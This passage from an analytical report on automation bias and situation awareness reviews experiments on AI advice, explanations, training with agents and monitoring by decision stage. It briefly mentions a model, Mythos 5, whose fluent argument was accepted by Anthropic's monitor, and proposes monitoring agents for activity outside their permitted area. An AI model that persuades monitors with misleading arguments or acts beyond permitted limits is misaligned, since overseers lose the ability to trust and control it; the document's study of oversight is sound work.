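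*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with one condition in which a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control over releasing the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving weapon release to them. This is evidence that the arrangement keeps pilots alert, but the arrangement gives them no way of knowing whether the computer has identified the target correctly. An alert pilot who receives a false identification will still release the weapon at the wrong target.

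Designers often have to choose between two arrangements that the 18 experiments never compared. In one, a machine assembles the whole picture and people decide what to do. In the other, people assemble the picture and a machine suggests what to do. The first has more automation at an early stage, but the second has a little at a late stage, where the first has none. Onnasch's team could rank two systems by degree of automation only when one had at least as much at every stage, so their method cannot show which of these arrangements is riskier.

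An error in shared information also affects more decisions than an error in a single recommendation. If the dispatcher's program recommends the wrong hospital for one patient, it misdirects one ambulance, but a road database that wrongly lists a bridge as open delays every ambulance sent that way, whether a person or a program plans the route.

The committee's advice therefore holds for the risk it addresses, that people will be unable to take over. A team that follows it by automating the early stages still needs to show where each item of information came from and how old it is, and to check a sample against separate evidence. Otherwise the people making the decision will share the same error, even though they are alert and confident.

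### Showing the data behind a recommendation

A modest redesign of the interpret stage is to show people the facts the machine worked from. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this in 2022 with 90 people recruited online (*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*). Each person played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided in ten trials whether to land a probe along a trajectory a computer proposed.

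One group saw only charts of the trajectory. A second group also saw information relevant to the landing: satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle. A third group saw the same information as the second and had to answer questions about it, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Everyone made a first decision, saw the computer's advice and then made a final decision.

Before seeing the computer's advice, people who saw only the charts agreed with it in about 60 to 85 per cent of trials, and people who also had the extra information agreed in 80 to 95 per cent. Because the computer was always right, agreeing with it meant making the correct decision. After seeing the advice, all groups agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time, and the extra information made no significant difference to final performance. The extra information took more effort to use, but participants found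 the task less frustrating with it.

Srivastava and colleagues also conclude that the information reduced over-reliance, but their experiment could not test this because the computer never gave wrong advice. They base the conclusion on the finding that people without the information changed their decisions to match the computer's more often. Those people had more wrong first decisions to correct, and changing to match the computer was always the correct response.

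The better first decisions are still useful, because people who had seen the conditions would have been better prepared to decide on their own if the computer had broken down before giving its advice. The data display is therefore a promising remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem, though the experiment did not include a breakdown. It would not have helped against a shared error, because it would have shown people the same false data the computer used.

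Some participants also had to mark each trajectory chart as good, bad or maybe. This had no significant benefit and tended to make the work more frustrating, so making people handle information is evidently not enough to make them use it better.

### Showing reasoning and uncertainty

Many designers also show an explanation of the machine's answer or its confidence level. On average, neither made a significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

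One reason is that an explanation adds to what people have to read. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how detailed explanations can overload busy people, who then default to accepting the advice. A clinician with a full waiting room may see three paragraphs of reasoning and assume that somebody has thought the matter through. The paper synthesizes earlier research and reports no experiment of its own, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

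Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. Suppose a doctor receives advice on 100 cases, and it is right in 80 and wrong in 20. She makes an error when she rejects right advice and decides correctly when she rejects wrong advice. The acceptance rates below are illustrative.

| What she sees | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 |
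| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 |
| Advice with a warning on doubtful cases | 56 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 |

The persuasive explanation produces the most correct decisions but also doubles the number of times she follows wrong advice. It would look best in a study that reported only average accuracy. The warning would be better if following wrong advice could kill a patient while rejecting right advice only meant another test.

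An explanation can help someone tell right advice from wrong only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. A language model can write an equally fluent argument for a right or a wrong answer. Anthropic's monitor accepted such an argument from Mythos 5, and a tired human reader could easily have done the same.

A confidence figure is quicker to read, but people may not use it as intended. *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) summarises experiments in which users tended to sort an AI's performance into good or bad instead of placing it on a continuous scale. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for every finding and handled mid-range probabilities worst. A sentence such as "this image comes from a portable machine, on which the software is often wrong" may be more useful than "70 per cent", because it gives the radiologist a reason to rely more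 on her own reading. This is a judgement based on those results and needs its own test.

The National Academies committee notes that greater transparency helps only once a person has turned their attention to the system. In the 2003 F-16 case, the Patriot crew had reportedly taken cover, so a better explanation on their screen would have made no difference.

### Asking for a judgement before the advice

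Another redesign requires people to record their own answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing measure because it makes people do some thinking they might otherwise skip. It should protect most against the form of automation bias in which people never look at the evidence.

Srivastava's experiment cannot show whether deciding before seeing the AI's advice helps, because every participant had to do so. A proper test would randomly assign some people to see the advice at once, and would include wrong advice. Deciding first would probably add time to every case, and people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. For readers like those in Agarwal's study, who already gave the AI too little weight, deciding first could do more harm than good.

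The recorded answers also show what the advice changed, whatever their effect on the person's thinking. Suppose a clinic later establishes the correct yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 scans, and the radiologist's first answer differed from the software's on 150 of them.

| On the 150 disagreements | Scans | She switched to the software's answer | She kept her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software was right | 100 | 60 | 40 |
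| The software was wrong | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The advice led her to correct 60 errors and make 20 new ones, so it helped overall. But she ended up right on only 90 of the 150 scans (the 60 she corrected and 30 where she rightly kept her own answer), and would have been right on 100 if she had always switched. She switched on 60 per cent of the scans where the software was right and 40 per cent of those where it was wrong, so she was only slightly able to tell when it was right. (The numbers are illustrative.) Without a record of her first answers, the clinic would see only her final accuracy and could not tell whether she needed to trust the software more or to judge better when to trust it.

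The comparison is blind to scans on which both were wrong from the start.

### Practising with the agent

Training can give people a mental model of a machine before they depend on it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared two ways of doing this with 60 people, nearly all of whom regularly played video games. Each person flew one aircraft in a simulated search while a software agent flew another. They had to identify targets and weapons, which meant flying close enough to be hit.

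Twenty people first read a six-page description of how the agent chose its route and what it was good at. Another 20 flew a practice round with the agent. The remaining 20 learned only the commands. All then flew four rounds of four minutes, with pauses for situation-awareness questions.

| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation | Questions right about the agent, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
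| None | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Description | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

The agent's aircraft could take more damage, and both prepared groups were quicker to send it after the weapons. The unprepared group worked this out in later rounds. The three groups did not differ significantly in their scores or their answers about the agent, and their awareness was similar.

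The measured benefit of 20 points was tiny, equal to the value of two identified targets. However, with 20 people per group and scores this spread out, the experiment could have missed a benefit of 100 points. The training was meant to improve people's understanding of what the agent was about to do. The awareness questions would not have detected such an improvement, because they covered matters such as where each aircraft was and how much damage it had taken.

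The description also had a drawback. Many of its readers left all the dangerous work to the agent and settled for about 1,300 points, 600 for identifying every target and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. Players who took some of the risk themselves could finish early and earn up to 1,260 more, though many lost points trying. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. The people who had practised were more willing to let the agent run on its own, but they reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a description with practice.

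The study is recent, but its agent followed fixed rules, so six pages could describe it fully and stay correct. A description of a language model leaves out much of what the model might do, and an update can make what it does cover out of date. Practice with a language model would therefore have to include its known failures and be repeated after each update.

People can also practise on the job by taking over the task at intervals. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which alternating between manual and automatic control kept people more engaged and preserved their skills. Either the person or the system can decide when to switch. According to a review the committee cites, people generally do better and are happier when they make that choice themselves, but a busy operator may have no attention to spare for it.

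### Detecting mismatched pictures from behaviour

A program could in principle detect from people's actions that their understanding of a situation differs from its record. If a dispatcher sends two ambulances to a call that the program has recorded as having one patient, either she has made a mistake or the record is wrong. The program could then display the question "Is there a second patient?"

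Walsh and Feigh have done part of the work this would require. They recorded how people searched for information in a decision task using city maps, then trained software to classify, from behaviour alone, whether a person was weighing the evidence systematically or using shortcuts. The software was wrong about 8 per cent of the time for one city and 19 per cent for the other. In preliminary results from a later experiment, people with an incomplete understanding of the task scored about 13 per cent lower, and people who also lacked an understanding of the AI scored about 22 per cent lower. Giving the AI an accurate model of the user saved time and effort but did not significantly raise the score.

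Recognising someone's style of deciding is easier than recognising a false belief, because people show their style in every trial but may act on a false belief only once. Rare mismatches would also produce many false alarms, as rare missiles did for Patriot. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions involve a mismatch, and a detector has the style classifier's 92 per cent accuracy from the better of the two cities, whether or not there is a mismatch. It would flag 46 real mismatches and 76 decisions without one. At the other city's 81 per cent, only about 40 of roughly 220 flags would be real. Users who learned that four in five flags were false would soon ignore them.

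Where the work allows it, a direct comparison is simpler than inferring what a person believes. The program could compare the number of ambulances the dispatcher sent with the number of patients on file. In an office, an agent could restate its objective before a costly step, and a person who attended the last meeting could correct it.

Neither method detects a shared error, because the dispatcher then does just what the program predicts.

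### What to monitor at each stage

Awareness is worth measuring even when nothing has gone wrong, because a fall in awareness is a reasonable early warning of worse performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, though this does not show that raising awareness would improve performance.

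The table proposes something to watch at each stage. "Experiment" means that controlled tests support the measure or show the problem it is meant to detect. "Judgement" means that the entry is based on accidents or on reasoning from them.

| Stage | What to measure | Sign of trouble | Who can act | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Age and origin of records, and how a random sample compares with new outside evidence | Old records that new evidence contradicts, or several displays fed by one source | The owner of the data, and a user with authority to hold the decision | Judgement |
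| Interpret | Person's and system's answers to the same questions, scored against a separate source | They differ, or they agree and the source contradicts both | The supervisor during the work, and the designer or trainer afterwards | Experiment for questioning people, judgement for comparing them with an AI |
| Decide | First and final answers, including some cases with known wrong advice | People switch to wrong advice about as often as to right advice | Whoever decides which cases get AI advice | Experiment for the problem, judgement for routine monitoring |
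| Act | Connections and changes, logged outside the agent's control, and refusals of harmless planted requests | Activity outside the permitted area, or refusals that fall during a session | An operator on duty who may stop the run | Experiment for planted requests, judgement for the rest |
| Review | Time from error to discovery, to notice and to correction of similar records | The same fault elsewhere, or findings that users never receive | A reviewer from outside the team who can order corrections | Judgement |

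Most of the experimental evidence comes from the middle of the cycle. Researchers can give 27 radiologists wrong advice in an afternoon, but a record takes years to go out of date, and nobody can randomly assign military commands to publish or withhold their investigations. The lack of experiments at the gather and review stages therefore doesn't mean that the problems there are smaller.

Each measure also needs someone with the authority to use it. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the June alert, and the analyst's remarks about Minab never reached the target database. A team adopting the table's measures should name someone in the fourth column before buying software for the second column, and test whether that person can stop the work.

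Monitoring everything closely would exhaust reviewers, so the amount of checking has to depend on how much harm an error could do and how many decisions it could reach. For a targeting database, this is a reason to start at the gather stage, by comparing a random sample of entries with new pictures before a campaign begins. The sample needs to be random because reviewers at Minab looked more closely only at targets that already seemed odd. If 5 per cent of entries are wrong and each check reliably finds the fault, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The sample would probably miss any particular school, but finding a wrong entry would show the commander that the list was unsafe to use without a wider check.
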